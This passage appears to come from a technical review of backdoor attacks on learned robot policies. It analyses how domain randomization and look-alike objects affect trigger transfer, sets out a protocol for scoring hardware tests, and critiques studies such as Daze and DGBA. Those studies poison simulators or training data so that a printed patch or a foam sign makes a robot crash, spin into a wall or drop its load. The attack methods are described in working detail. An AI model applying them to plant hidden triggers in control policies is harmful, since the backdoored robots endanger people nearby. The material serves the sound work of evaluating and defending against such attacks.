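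No controlled study appears to have varied the developer's randomization and measured ASR on a real robot. The closest experiment, on the TurtleBot3, varied the attacker's trigger augmentation rather than the developer's randomization, and ASR fell from 83.5% to 56.7% without the augmentation. The three cases below are therefore inferences from the objective, with some support from experiments on image classifiers.

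### When the trigger varies too

If the trigger appears in many sizes, angles and lighting conditions during training, a policy that responds to only one of them has a high loss on the rest, so training pushes it towards features that all the versions share. The backdoor should then transfer better if the real trigger's appearance falls within the range used in training. The photographs by Li and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues support this for classifiers. Rathbun and colleagues also varied their foam trigger slightly in simulation, but did not test a fixed one for comparison.

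The geometry determines how much of the range of apparent trigger sizes the developer's own randomization covers. In the 84-pixel image described earlier, a 20 cm patch 2 m away is 7.3 pixels wide. If the developer moves the simulated camera up to 20 cm forward or back, the width varies only between about 6.6 and 8.1 pixels. This does little to prepare the policy for the same patch at 1 m, where it is 14.5 pixels wide. A simulated robot that drives towards the patch covers a much wider range by doing its task, as long as the poisoned examples include the whole approach.

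The argument about averages also applies to the trigger. Suppose a policy's squared error in turn rate averages 0.01 (rad/s)² over all simulated appearances of the trigger. If half of those appearances resemble the real trigger, the average squared error on that half is at most 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14 rad/s. If only 2% resemble it, the limit rises to 0.5, or about 0.7 rad/s. The true error may be far below these limits, but a high average ASR in simulation guarantees little about conditions that were rare in training.

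The training data also has to cover the scene and the trigger together. If an attacker poisons only bright scenes while the developer trains on both bright and dark ones, the data will include dark scenes and the trigger, but never the trigger in a dark scene.

Some variation damages the trigger instead of broadening it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) notes that cropping or flipping images after the attacker has added the trigger can obscure it and make the attack less effective. In a simulated room, a randomly placed box could also hide the trigger. A control policy would then train on an ordinary-looking image labeled with the attacker's action, which weakens the link it learns between the trigger and that action and may also make it worse at its proper task.

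### When the scene varies but the trigger stays the same

When training varies the walls, lighting and furniture but keeps the trigger fixed, only the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's action. Scene randomization should therefore help the backdoor work in rooms the policy has never seen.

But the objective doesn't reward the policy for tolerating changes in the trigger itself. A policy that responds to any orange patch of about the right size would have the same loss on the training data as one that responds only to an exact arrangement of pixels, so which one training produces depends on the network and on chance. The response can be very narrow, as it was for the three-pixel square that Li and colleagues moved.

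Drawing new values at every step may strengthen both effects. Jin and colleagues attribute its benefit to better attention to task-relevant objects rather than the background. In a poisoned example, the trigger is also task-relevant because it determines the target output. A policy trained this way should ignore the room more completely, but it could still depend on the trigger's exact look.

If the same patch was pasted into the same part of every simulated image, an ASR of 99% over a thousand randomized rooms shows that the trigger works in different rooms, but not that it works when its own appearance changes. A real patch with a shadow across it could still fail.

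### When harmless objects look like the trigger

Randomization can also put objects that resemble the trigger into training scenes where the robot acts correctly. A random tablecloth may have an orange square on it, or a random object may have the same outline as the trigger. Simulated sensor faults may also resemble the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their real depth camera record zeros in parts of the image, and a developer who simulates such faults adds odd-shaped patches that the policy should ignore.

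If the policy can't distinguish these frames from the poisoned ones, it receives contradictory instructions for the same input. Take a robot that should drive straight, with a correct turn rate of 0, while the attacker wants 2.0 rad/s, the maximum in the TurtleBot3 experiment. Let s be the share of poisoned frames among all the frames that look alike. A learner that minimizes squared error chooses the turn rate a that minimizes

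s × (a − 2.0)² + (1 − s) × (a − 0)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 2.0 × s. With equal shares, s is 0.5 and the policy turns at 1.0 rad/s. If the attacker weights poisoned frames more heavily, s is their weighted share.

The average is the best output only under squared error. Jin and colleagues trained their main VLA model on absolute error, for which the best output is the median. Other policies predict a probability for each possible action and sample one, so they can output either action. The table shows all three cases for frames that the policy can't tell apart.

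| Look-alike frames for each poisoned frame | Squared error: turn rate | Absolute error: turn rate | Probabilities: chance of the attacker's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s | 100% |
| 1/4 | 1.6 rad/s | 2.0 rad/s | 80% |
| 1 | 1.0 rad/s | anything from 0 to 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 rad/s | 0 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2 rad/s | 0 | 10% |

With training on absolute error, the backdoor keeps its full strength until look-alikes outnumber poisoned frames, and then disappears. With squared error, it weakens gradually as look-alikes are added. The 0.2 tolerance from the model intersection would equal 0.4 rad/s here, so an output of 1.6 rad/s would barely count as a successful attack. An output of 1.0 rad/s would count as a failure, even though it would turn the robot 57 degrees in one second.

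Reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected reward across all the frames the policy can't distinguish, rather than averaging labels in this way. If responding to the trigger-like signal causes a crash in harmless frames, a small share of such frames may outweigh a mild penalty for ignoring the signal in poisoned ones. The outcome depends on the size of the rewards as well as the share of each kind of frame.

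Attackers usually poison little data, so a few look-alikes can match the number of poisoned frames. At a poisoning rate of 1%, adding look-alikes to another 1% of all frames makes the two equally common. The look-alikes must also be indistinguishable from the trigger to the policy, which is harder to achieve. If the trigger is a plus sign and the harmless objects are plain squares, a network can learn to respond to the plus sign and ignore the squares. The look-alikes then narrow the range of patterns that activate the backdoor without removing it. On hardware, blur or distance may erase the detail that separated the two, and the policy could respond weakly or not at all.

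A developer who chooses variations only for their effect on task performance may miss this protection. Jin and colleagues found that adding irrelevant objects alone raised average success by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for varying camera position and 19.5 for varying table height. Yet irrelevant objects are the most likely source of look-alikes, whereas moving the camera tends to widen the range of conditions under which a trigger that is part of the room will fire. The variations that most improve an ordinary policy therefore probably also do the most to strengthen a backdoor with that kind of trigger.

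### What a broad trigger costs the attacker

A backdoor that responds to more versions of its trigger is also likely to respond to more things that are not the trigger. A policy that responds to any orange patch, from any angle and in any light, may also respond to a traffic cone or a worker's vest. Triggers that resemble mud on a road clearly have this problem, because roads often have real mud on them. The sign classifier with a rotation trigger, described earlier, sometimes responded to angles near the chosen one.

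Even a low rate of accidental firing adds up on a robot. A camera that captures 20 images per second produces 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. A backdoor that fired on one in 100,000 of those images would fire about six times per shift. At one in 10 million, it would fire about once in 17 shifts. These rates are illustrative, and real errors would not be spread evenly. A single mistaken command may have little effect after the control stack smooths it, but a poster that resembles the trigger could set off a long series of commands every time the robot passes.

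Accidental firing can expose the backdoor by lowering the clean success rate. It can also endanger people near the robot when no attacker is present. The TurtleBot3's clean success rate was only two percentage points below the unpoisoned policy's, which suggests that accidental firing rarely caused the robot to fail its task in the test room. But Huang and colleagues report no trials with objects chosen to resemble the trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would behave in a more cluttered building.

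A broad trigger is also harder to teach. Rathbun and colleagues say that varying the foam's appearance made the target action harder to learn. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, each added angle, distance or lighting condition leaves fewer examples for the others. A thousand poisoned frames spread evenly over five distances, five angles and four kinds of light provide ten for each combination. The attacker doesn't need every combination because networks can generalize to some missing ones, but the response may be weak at the edges of the range. Raising the poisoning rate would add examples but risk harming the proper task. On the TurtleBot3, tripling the rate from 5% to 15% raised ASR from 83.5% to 89.4% but lowered clean success from 89.1% to 81.6%.

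## Designing and scoring a hardware test

Huang and colleagues measured changes at a higher poisoning rate, but whether those changes are real depends on how many runs each percentage is based on and what counted as a success. An evaluator should set both before the first run, because someone could easily adjust the definition of success afterwards until the results look convincing.

Robotics papers often run few trials and report them incompletely. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that used a real robot, 19 never stated how many trials they ran, and the most common number per condition was ten. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that 10 to 20 trials without a confidence interval are typical, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual limit for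 robot manipulation. Abuelsamen endorses a procedure by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which researchers write the success criterion before the run, have someone else do the scoring, match the starting positions, mix the conditions within one session and report raw counts. A backdoor test needs these steps too, along with controls for the trigger.

### Putting numbers on the target behaviour

"The robot turns right" is too vague to score. On the TurtleBot3, the target for a right turn was 60% of top speed and 90% of the maximum turn rate, or 0.13 m/s and 1.8 rad/s. A workable threshold would be a command of at least 1.4 rad/s to the right in five consecutive images, followed by a heading change of at least 15 degrees within a second. The 1.4 rad/s minimum is based on the 0.2 tolerance from the model intersection, applied to this robot's turn rate.

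The minimum duration required for a success has to suit the behaviour. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, a patch straight ahead leaves the image after about 0.3 seconds of turning at 1.8 rad/s, so the turn may be brief. Requiring a full second of turning could lead testers to score a working backdoor as a failure.

The threshold must also separate the attack from ordinary driving. Another target behavior in the same study was driving straight ahead at 90% of top speed, which a good policy also does in an empty corridor. This behavior is recognizable as an attack only if there is an obstacle ahead that a clean policy would steer around.

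A single pass-or-fail score loses too much information when an arm's target behaviour has several steps. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* uses five stages to score simulated attempts to put a trigger cup on a plate. The gripper must come within 8 cm of the cup, grasp it with both fingers, lift it by at least 5 cm and let go. The cup must then stay almost motionless within 5.2 cm of the plate's centre for 12 control steps. Under the older attacks tested for comparison, the arm nearly always reached for the cup, but in one case about half of all runs failed between lifting and releasing it. The policy would have appeared to ignore the trigger if only the final placement had been scored.

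### Measuring the policy in simulation

The evaluator next runs the same policy in the simulator with the same threshold. The loss in transfer is the simulated attack success rate minus the real one. Both tests need to use the same distances and angles, or the difference will also reflect one test being harder than the other. For a policy trained on recordings, the nearest equivalent is to feed it recordings that contain the trigger and were held back from training, then compare its output with the target action.

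A hardware test is still worth running after a low score in simulation. Abuelsamen cites an ordinary policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Simulated runs can replace some real ones if their results are closely correlated, but even then one method cut hardware trials by at most a quarter.

### Clean, triggered and harmless-object trials

On the robot, the policy should run with nothing added to the scene, with the trigger, and with a harmless object of similar size in the same place. If the evaluator has an unpoisoned policy trained in the same way, it should run in all three scenes too. Each combination measures something different:

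| | Nothing added | Harmless object | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned policy | Difficulty of the task | Effect of any new object | Effect of this object without a backdoor |
| Backdoored policy | Cost of the poisoning | Accidental firing | Response to the trigger |

The test needs the harmless object because any unfamiliar object can disrupt a policy. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, an unpoisoned VLA model, OpenVLA, failed in 32.3% of simulated runs with the trigger object present. Its failure rate in published tests without the object was 23.5%, although the protocols may differ. A good harmless object matches the trigger in size and effect on other sensors but lacks the feature the attacker used. For a printed floor patch, that could be another printed patch with a different pattern.

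The order of the runs also matters, because daylight changes, batteries run down and grippers wear. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a blind procedure for comparing ordinary policies on a robot. All the policies run in random order from each starting position before the test moves to the next, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running. An evaluator can shuffle the three scenes in the same way. The person who places the trigger will know it is there, but a second person can score the run from the recorded path without seeing the video.

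Recordings also catch clerical mistakes. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) checked one operator's scores for 1,340 runs on a small robot arm against the recordings and found 27 errors. Correcting them reduced the successes from 473 to 463. That hardly changes the overall rate, but one wrong entry in a set of ten runs changes the ASR by ten percentage points.

### Changing one condition at a time

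Suppose the baseline is a patch 1 m away, facing the robot, in normal room light, in the middle of the route, with the original camera. Testing two alternative settings each for distance, angle, light, placement and sensor, changing one factor at a time, adds ten conditions. With 20 triggered runs per condition, the evaluator needs 220 runs. Testing every combination of three settings for five factors would take 243 conditions and 4,860 runs.

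Because small losses can combine, the evaluator should test the most harmful settings together after the single-factor runs. The evaluator should then run another batch, using software to choose all five settings at random for each run. This batch estimates ASR across the whole range but reveals little about any one factor.

Evaluators also need clean runs under the altered conditions. Cowling tested five trained copies of one type of policy, none with a backdoor, in bright and dim light. The arm started moving in 16 of 50 runs in bright light but in only 2 of 50 in dim light. An evaluator who tested a trigger only in dim light could have concluded from a motionless arm that the trigger had stopped working or, if the attack was meant to stop the arm, that it had succeeded. Cowling measured the light at six points for every set of runs, which is more precise than recording it as "dim".

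Abuelsamen proposes 40 runs per factor to rank the factors by how much harm they do. To claim that a particular factor lowered success, the proposal requires 101 runs under the changed condition and 101 at the baseline. These numbers come from calculations for ordinary tasks, and nobody has run the full protocol.

### Recording the policy's output as well as the motion

For each run, the evaluator should store the image as the network received it, the policy's raw output, the command that the control stack sent to the motors, and the measured motion. The last three show where an attack failed:

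| Policy's raw output | Executed motion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Target action | Target action | The attack succeeded |
| Target action | Something else | The control stack or motors prevented it |
| Something else | Something else | The policy missed the trigger |
| Something else | Looks like the target | Another cause, such as an emergency stop |

The second row is a realistic outcome on industrial arms. Zhang and colleagues point out that an arm's controller may clip or reject a motion that exceeds its limits, or stop the arm altogether. For the robot's operator, a suppressed command means the safety system worked. It still proves that the backdoor exists, and a different controller might let the command through.

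In Cowling's results, the arm never started in 282 of the 1,340 runs. The commanded positions had also stayed close to the starting pose, with a median change of 6 or 7 degrees depending on the policy, so the arm was following the policy's commands. Without these logs, the cause could have been mistaken for a motor fault.

Every record needs a timestamp. On the TurtleBot3, software paired a camera image with a laser scan if they were up to 0.15 seconds apart. A robot turning at 1.8 rad/s rotates about 15 degrees in that time, so a carelessly kept log could match a command to an image in which the patch was somewhere else.

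### Counting frames and counting runs

Per-frame ASR is the share of images containing the trigger for which the policy's output meets the threshold. Per-episode ASR is the share of complete runs in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs.

At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the TurtleBot3 takes about 5.5 seconds to cross a 1.2 m stretch of route where a patch is visible. At 22 images per second, the policy receives about 120 images of the patch. If each image independently had a 2% chance of triggering the backdoor, the backdoor would fire at least once in 91% of runs (1 − 0.98¹²⁰).

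Neighbouring images share the same print, light and approximate viewpoint, so the 120 images are not independent chances for the backdoor to fire. The laser scanner also updates only about seven times per second, so about three consecutive images share each scan. At the extreme, a policy could fire on every image in 2% of runs and on none in the others. The per-frame ASR would still be 2%, but the per-episode ASR would fall from 91% to 2%.

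A standard formula for grouped data shows how much precision a per-frame ASR loses to this correlation. It gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images in a run and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images from that run. A run of 120 images is equivalent to about nine independent images if ρ is 0.1, and about two if ρ is 0.5. If the policy responds in 1,080 of 1,200 images from ten such runs, treating the images as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. With ρ at 0.5, the 1,200 images are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 70% to 97%.

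The attack can also change how many images are counted. A robot that turns away may lose sight of the patch after six images, whereas one that stops in front of it can add hundreds of successful images from a single run. If a policy responds only in the last 30 of 120 images on every approach, its per-frame ASR is 25% and its per-episode ASR is 100%. An evaluator should therefore judge the danger by the per-episode rate and use the per-frame rate to find the distances or angles at which the policy responds.

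Many arm policies predict a series of actions from one image, so they don't use most of the images that the camera records. In Cowling's tests, a policy called ACT carried out 100 actions per prediction at about 30 per second, so it used a new image only every 3.3 seconds. A trigger that is visible for one second may never reach the network of such a policy. Its per-frame ASR should include only the images from which it made a prediction.

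### What ten or eighty runs can establish

The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are consistent with an observed rate p in n runs. At 95% confidence, z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is (1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or about 60% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula gives 71% to 109%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%, and for 10 successes in 10 runs it gives a range of zero width. For this reason, *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0% or 100%.

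| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 46 of 80 | 57.5% | 47–68% |
| 72 of 80 | 90% | 81–95% |

Scores of nine out of ten and ten out of ten are too close to rank one attack above the other. When Cowling ran the same trained policies twice on the same ten object placements, the two scores differed by two successes on average. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per policy, according to *Physical AI*. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a single rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

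Showing that a backdoor exists can take far fewer runs than measuring how often it fires. Suppose an evaluator runs the robot from ten starting positions, once with the trigger and once with the harmless object. In nine of the ten pairs, only the trigger produces the target behaviour, and in the tenth neither does. If the trigger made no difference, all nine pairs would go the same way only about 0.4% of the time. Ten pairs can therefore give strong evidence that the robot responds to the trigger, but the exact rate remains very uncertain.

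Smaller effects need more pairs. Abuelsamen gives 57 pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the two outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. Graded scores, such as the five stages for the cup, can reduce the number of trials needed. In one case Abuelsamen cites, establishing a difference took 80 trials with yes-or-no scores but only 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* proposes tests for graded scores that let the evaluator check the result as the runs come in. Without a test designed for repeated checks, stopping as soon as the results look good makes false findings more likely.

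A confidence interval covers only the variation present in the runs. Ten runs past one printed patch in one position are no evidence about a second print or another part of the room. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark that reports Wilson intervals for ten trials, notes that these intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. When Cowling trained one VLA model four times on the same 50 demonstrations, the four copies succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 runs. A buyer testing one delivered policy can ignore variation between training runs, but a researcher who claims that an attack method works should train and test several policies.

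### Target success, disruption and the baseline

The disruption rate, unlike ASR, counts every triggered run in which the proper task fails, for any reason. In the real-arm test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the attacker wanted the arm to put a blue cup on a plate. The arm did so in 46 of 80 triggered runs but failed at its proper task in 72. In the other 26 failed runs, it completed neither task.

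The 90% disruption rate needs a correction because the arm was unreliable even without the trigger. The backdoored policy succeeded in 48 of 80 clean runs, so it failed in 40%:

disruption above baseline = 90% − 40% = 50 points

With 80 runs in each condition, a 95% interval for this difference is about 36 to 61 points. The difference can also understate the trigger's effect. Only 60% of runs would have succeeded without the trigger, so it could have lowered the success rate by at most 60 points. If the trigger never made a run succeed that would otherwise have failed, it caused about 50 / 60, or 83%, of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

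The correction varies widely between the four tasks in that test. In the hardest, a two-step task, the policy failed in 70% of clean runs and 90% of triggered ones, a difference of 20 points. In another, the failure rate rose from 30% to 100%. These differences are rough, since each task had 20 runs per condition, but they are large enough that a tester should report the baseline for each task separately. A stricter baseline would be the unpoisoned policy's failure rate with the same cup on the table, since the cup itself can get in the way.

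The target success rate often needs little correction. In the simulated tests, the unpoisoned models never completed the attacker's task, even with the trigger object present. But if the attacker's target is a right turn on a wheeled robot, a clean policy may make the same turn to avoid an obstacle. The evaluator should then subtract the rate at which the target behaviour occurs with the harmless object.

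### When the trigger does not fire

If a known trigger fails in all 20 runs, the Wilson interval still includes a true ASR of up to 16% under the conditions tested. The trigger may have been outside the camera's view or hidden when it mattered. It may also have been smaller, darker or at a steeper angle than any version in the training data, or the policy may have no backdoor.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator who has a triggered image from the original simulator or dataset can feed it directly to the policy. If the output is normal, the policy may never have learned the backdoor, it may have lost it in later training, or the evaluator may have the wrong trigger. If the policy gives the target action, the backdoor exists and something in the physical test kept it from firing. The evaluator can then add the same digital trigger to images from the real camera. If the policy gives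 the target action again, the problem is probably the printed object or its lighting; otherwise, it is more likely the surroundings or the other sensors.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such check. A thousand runs without an accident would put the accident rate below about 0.4%, but only for scenes like the ones tested. If none of those scenes contained the trigger, the result sets no limit on the accident rate when the trigger is present.

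Comparing clean success rates hardly helps either. On the TurtleBot3, the rates for the unpoisoned and backdoored policies were only two percentage points apart. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 3,500 runs of each policy. Even then, the tester would know only that one policy was slightly worse, which randomness in training can also cause.

Testing likely trigger objects is slow and can easily miss a backdoor. Ten runs with each of 50 objects take 500 runs, and even if no run shows an effect, each object could still have an ASR of up to 28% in the positions tested. The real trigger could also be a 51st object, or the arm's own starting pose. Clean runs can expose a backdoor that fires by accident, so an unexplained swerve deserves investigation, but seeing none is very weak evidence that a policy has no backdoor. For a policy from an untrusted source,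 the tester also has to check where the training data and simulator came from.

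## Policies poisoned in a simulator and run on real robots

In 2026, two research groups tested on hardware whether a backdoor planted in an untrusted simulator can survive the policy's move to a robot. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning were tested only in simulators, and most required writing the trigger directly into the policy's input, which a physical attacker can't do.

### Attacks that stayed in the simulator

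In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned policies that were learning to play six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the newest game image. When the patch was present during training, they changed the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for a targeted attack. An Atari policy gets its images directly from the game, so the patch had the same size, position and shade every time.

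In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) objected that such attacks suit only simple systems. An attacker can't rewrite a self-driving car's camera image at will, because it depends on the car's surroundings, but can influence it by driving another car. Their trigger is therefore an opponent's behaviour. In four simulated contests between humanoid or four-legged bodies, the opponent briefly stands still, and the backdoored policy then tries to lose as fast as possible. Its winning rate fell by 17% to 37%. Such a trigger should be easier to carry over to real robots, since any sensor that can detect the opponent can record it. But it could easily fire by accident, because harmless robots also stand still.

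*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) still sorts reinforcement learning backdoors by whether the trigger is another agent's behaviour or a change to the policy's observation. Several later attacks changed the observation. BadRL, a 2024 attack by Cui and colleagues, poisons only the states in which the target action would do the most harm. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) altered the observations and rewards of each training episode after it finished, so they could fit the changes to what had happened. They report an attack success rate of 100% in six simulated environments.

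They measured that rate by adding the trigger to every observation of a clean episode and calculating how likely the policy was to choose the target action. In one environment, a simulated car with 16 laser readings, the trigger was a set of readings that placed a vase on each of the car's four sides, although the environment contained only one vase. The paper's proofs assume a trigger that never occurs in normal operation, and these impossible readings meet that assumption. A physical trigger has to be something that real sensors can record, so at best it is rare in normal operation.

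*TooBadRL* (2025) chooses which of the policy's inputs to alter, when to alter them and what values to write. Its attack success rate reached 99.94% on Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm with two links. The paper presents its results as evidence that the attack is feasible in practical deployment, but an attacker can't set a robot's joint readings to chosen values by leaving an object in a room.

### How Daze makes ignoring the trigger costly

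The attack on the intersection robot is called Daze. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward. A malicious supplier of such a simulator can't see or change the reward, so Rathbun and colleagues designed the attack to manipulate what happens after each action, which the supplier does control.

In about 1% of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy's response is close to the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the policy choose again from the same position, so the policy loses no reward by following the trigger. Any other response brings the penalty described earlier, a period of random motion. This period is longer when the response is further from the target, so training can improve the response gradually. The developer's reward code records the poor results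 of the random motion as it would any others.

The method depends on a simple inequality. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a policy can expect after taking action a in state s. In every state,

max Q(s, a) ≥ average of Q(s, a′) over random actions a′

The two sides are equal only if all actions are equally good, which is rare in a useful task, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the task is.

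On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the trigger in 1% of steps, ASR was 40.3% for the shortest penalty setting and 92.4% for one eight times as long. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% at the longer setting lowered ASR to 85.8%. A developer who finds few odd-looking observations therefore can't conclude that any backdoor must be weak.

The 1% figure also leaves out the steps the robot spent in the penalty state, which made up another 2.3% of training steps on the intersection task. A developer could look for these steps by comparing the policy's commands with the motion the simulator executed. The comparison might be inconclusive, because developers often add random disturbances to the commands as part of domain randomization. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can inspect. They point out that existing defences need clean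 data for comparison, which a poisoned simulator doesn't provide.

During this training the trigger appears for one step, but the real foam stays in view. A robot that keeps taking the triggered action can reach situations that were rare in training, such as driving at full speed right beside the other robot. The policy might respond differently there, and only complete runs with the trigger in place would show whether it does.

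### Simulator scores under a "real world" heading

Rathbun and colleagues designed two tasks for real robots. One was the intersection, and in the other a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, carried a red ball on a plate to a table 3 m away. The Fetch also used stacks of eight depth images, and its trigger was again a foam plus sign hanging from the ceiling. Its target action was to drive forward at full speed while turning sharply left. For both tasks, they slightly varied the foam's position, size and depth values in the simulator.

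The scores in their results table come from the simulated training phase, as the caption and text state, although the table lists both tasks under "Real World Environments". The scores are averages over 100 runs and five training seeds, where a seed is one complete training run with its own random numbers. Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous commands because both were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions.

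| Attack (simulator scores) | Intersection: ASR | Intersection: clean reward | Fetch: ASR | Fetch: clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 92.3% | 226.7 | 93.2% | 392.7 |
| TrojDRL, adapted | 65.5% | 223.8 | 5.4% | 375.4 |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 99.8% | 158.6 | 74.5% | 404.3 |
| No poisoning | – | 238.4 | – | 441.3 |

The 92.3% and 93.2%, both shares of single states, are therefore where a measurement of transfer would start.

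Daze reduced the intersection policy's clean reward by about 5% and the Fetch policy's by about 11%. The Fetch policies also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 89 points compared with 19 without poisoning. SleeperNets' attack success rate on the Fetch task had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across training seeds, which is possible only if the backdoor worked in some trained policies and almost completely failed in others.

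### What Daze did on the two robots

For the hardware tests, Rathbun and colleagues surrounded their matching rooms with flat walls to keep other objects out of view. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but the researchers found that the noise had little effect on the policies' performance.

The evidence that the backdoor works on hardware consists of videos of the robots and plots of their speeds. In one video of the intersection, the other robot stops for a while and then turns off. The poisoned robot waits several seconds for the other robot when there is no foam, but when the foam is present it begins to stop, then detects the trigger, drives on and crashes. The Fetch normally moves slowly towards the table with the ball balanced on its plate. When the foam is in view, it immediately spins left, hits a nearby wall and drops the ball.

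The speed plots match the videos. At the intersection, the triggered robot accelerated forward and almost never turned. The Fetch drove forward with and without the trigger, so its forward speed doesn't show the trigger's effect, but its turning does. It turned at a range of rates in normal operation and made almost nothing but left turns when the foam was present.

The appendix describes the rooms, sensors, rewards and trigger in detail, but it doesn't report the number of hardware trials or the hardware ASR. It also doesn't say whether any triggered runs failed. The plots for each task come from two runs, but it is unclear whether this means one with the trigger and one without, or two of each. Taking many speed readings within a run doesn't make up for the lack of further runs.

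The Fetch results are the more convincing of the two. At the intersection, the target action is to drive forward, which a clean policy also does once the way is clear. Foam in front of the camera could hide part of the other robot or disturb the depth image, and an unpoisoned policy might then drive on by mistake. The Fetch robot's sharp left turn into a wall is harder to explain as confusion, especially since the attackers chose that exact action. Rathbun and colleagues report no hardware runs with a harmless piece of foam or an unpoisoned policy, either of which would have tested whether the foam simply confused the policy. Kiourti and colleagues did test unpoisoned policies on Atari games, and the trigger had no effect on them.

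These runs make it very likely that a backdoor from a poisoned simulator can work on a real robot, at least in a room built to match the simulator. They can't be used to estimate how often it would work.

### A printed patch for a camera and a laser scanner

The study that does report hardware rates has two versions, which explain the results differently. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first presented an attack called DGBA in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, and later revised the paper as *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*.

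Their TurtleBot3 had a colour camera and a laser scanner. Software shrank the camera images from 640 by 480 pixels to 84 by 84 and reduced the scanner's 360 distance readings to 36. The robot had to drive indoors from a fixed starting point to a goal without hitting stationary obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. The attackers wanted it to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight at the obstacle or stop.

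The attackers first trained a normal navigation policy in the Gazebo simulator, then continued training while adding patches to 5% of the steps. They chose these steps by their advantage, the difference between the reward that followed a step and the reward the policy's value network had predicted. Steps with a large difference change the policy most, so poisoning them should have more effect than poisoning random steps.

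A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, produced a slightly different patch for each poisoned image. Each patch was 16 by 16 pixels, about a fifth as wide as the image. For the hardware test, the attackers enlarged one of these patches and printed it. The print had little fine detail for the camera to lose because the patch had so few pixels.

The attack by Huang and colleagues requires more access than they describe, which is only the ability to add triggered samples to the training data. Their method also adds a separate penalty to the policy's updates for failing to produce the target action, and it ranks steps using the value network's estimates. Someone who runs the training on a customer's behalf could do both, but a supplier of data or of a simulator normally couldn't.

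### Hardware rates with two training algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and TRPO, an older algorithm that enforces a similar limit more strictly. All the rates below come from the real robot with its control stack switched on.

| Attack on the TurtleBot3 | PPO: clean success | PPO: ASR | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: ASR |
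|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA has the highest ASR with both algorithms, so its lead is less likely to depend on one lucky training run. Huang and colleagues attribute the generally lower ASRs under TRPO to that algorithm's robustness. TrojDRL doesn't fit this explanation, since its ASR rose by more than nine points. It also lost nearly 11 points of clean success under TRPO, which might be enough to make a buyer suspicious if they had a clean policy for comparison.

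The patch lies in front of an obstacle that any good policy would turn to avoid, but the table gives no ASR for the unpoisoned policies. Part of the 11.9% for SleeperNets could therefore be normal driving, which would make the true effect of its trigger even smaller.

Huang and colleagues don't state how many runs they made. If they tested the three older attacks the same number of times under PPO, they must have run each more than 200 times, because 200 or fewer runs can't produce all three of the reported scores, 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0%, after rounding. With exactly 200 runs, for example, the closest possible scores to 21.3% are 21.0% and 21.5%.

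More than 200 triggered runs per attack would be an unusually large robot experiment and would rule out chance as the reason for DGBA's lead. But the percentages could also be averages of batches of different sizes, in which case the total might be much smaller. With 20 runs per attack, a lead of about 26 points over BadRL would be only weak evidence that DGBA is better. The raw counts would show how many runs there were.

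### What the ablations show

Huang and colleagues ran three ablations on the real robot, each removing one part of the method to measure how much that part contributes. All three used PPO and 5% poisoning.

| Version of DGBA | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch instead of the diffusion model | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| No augmentation of the patch | 88.5% | 56.7% |
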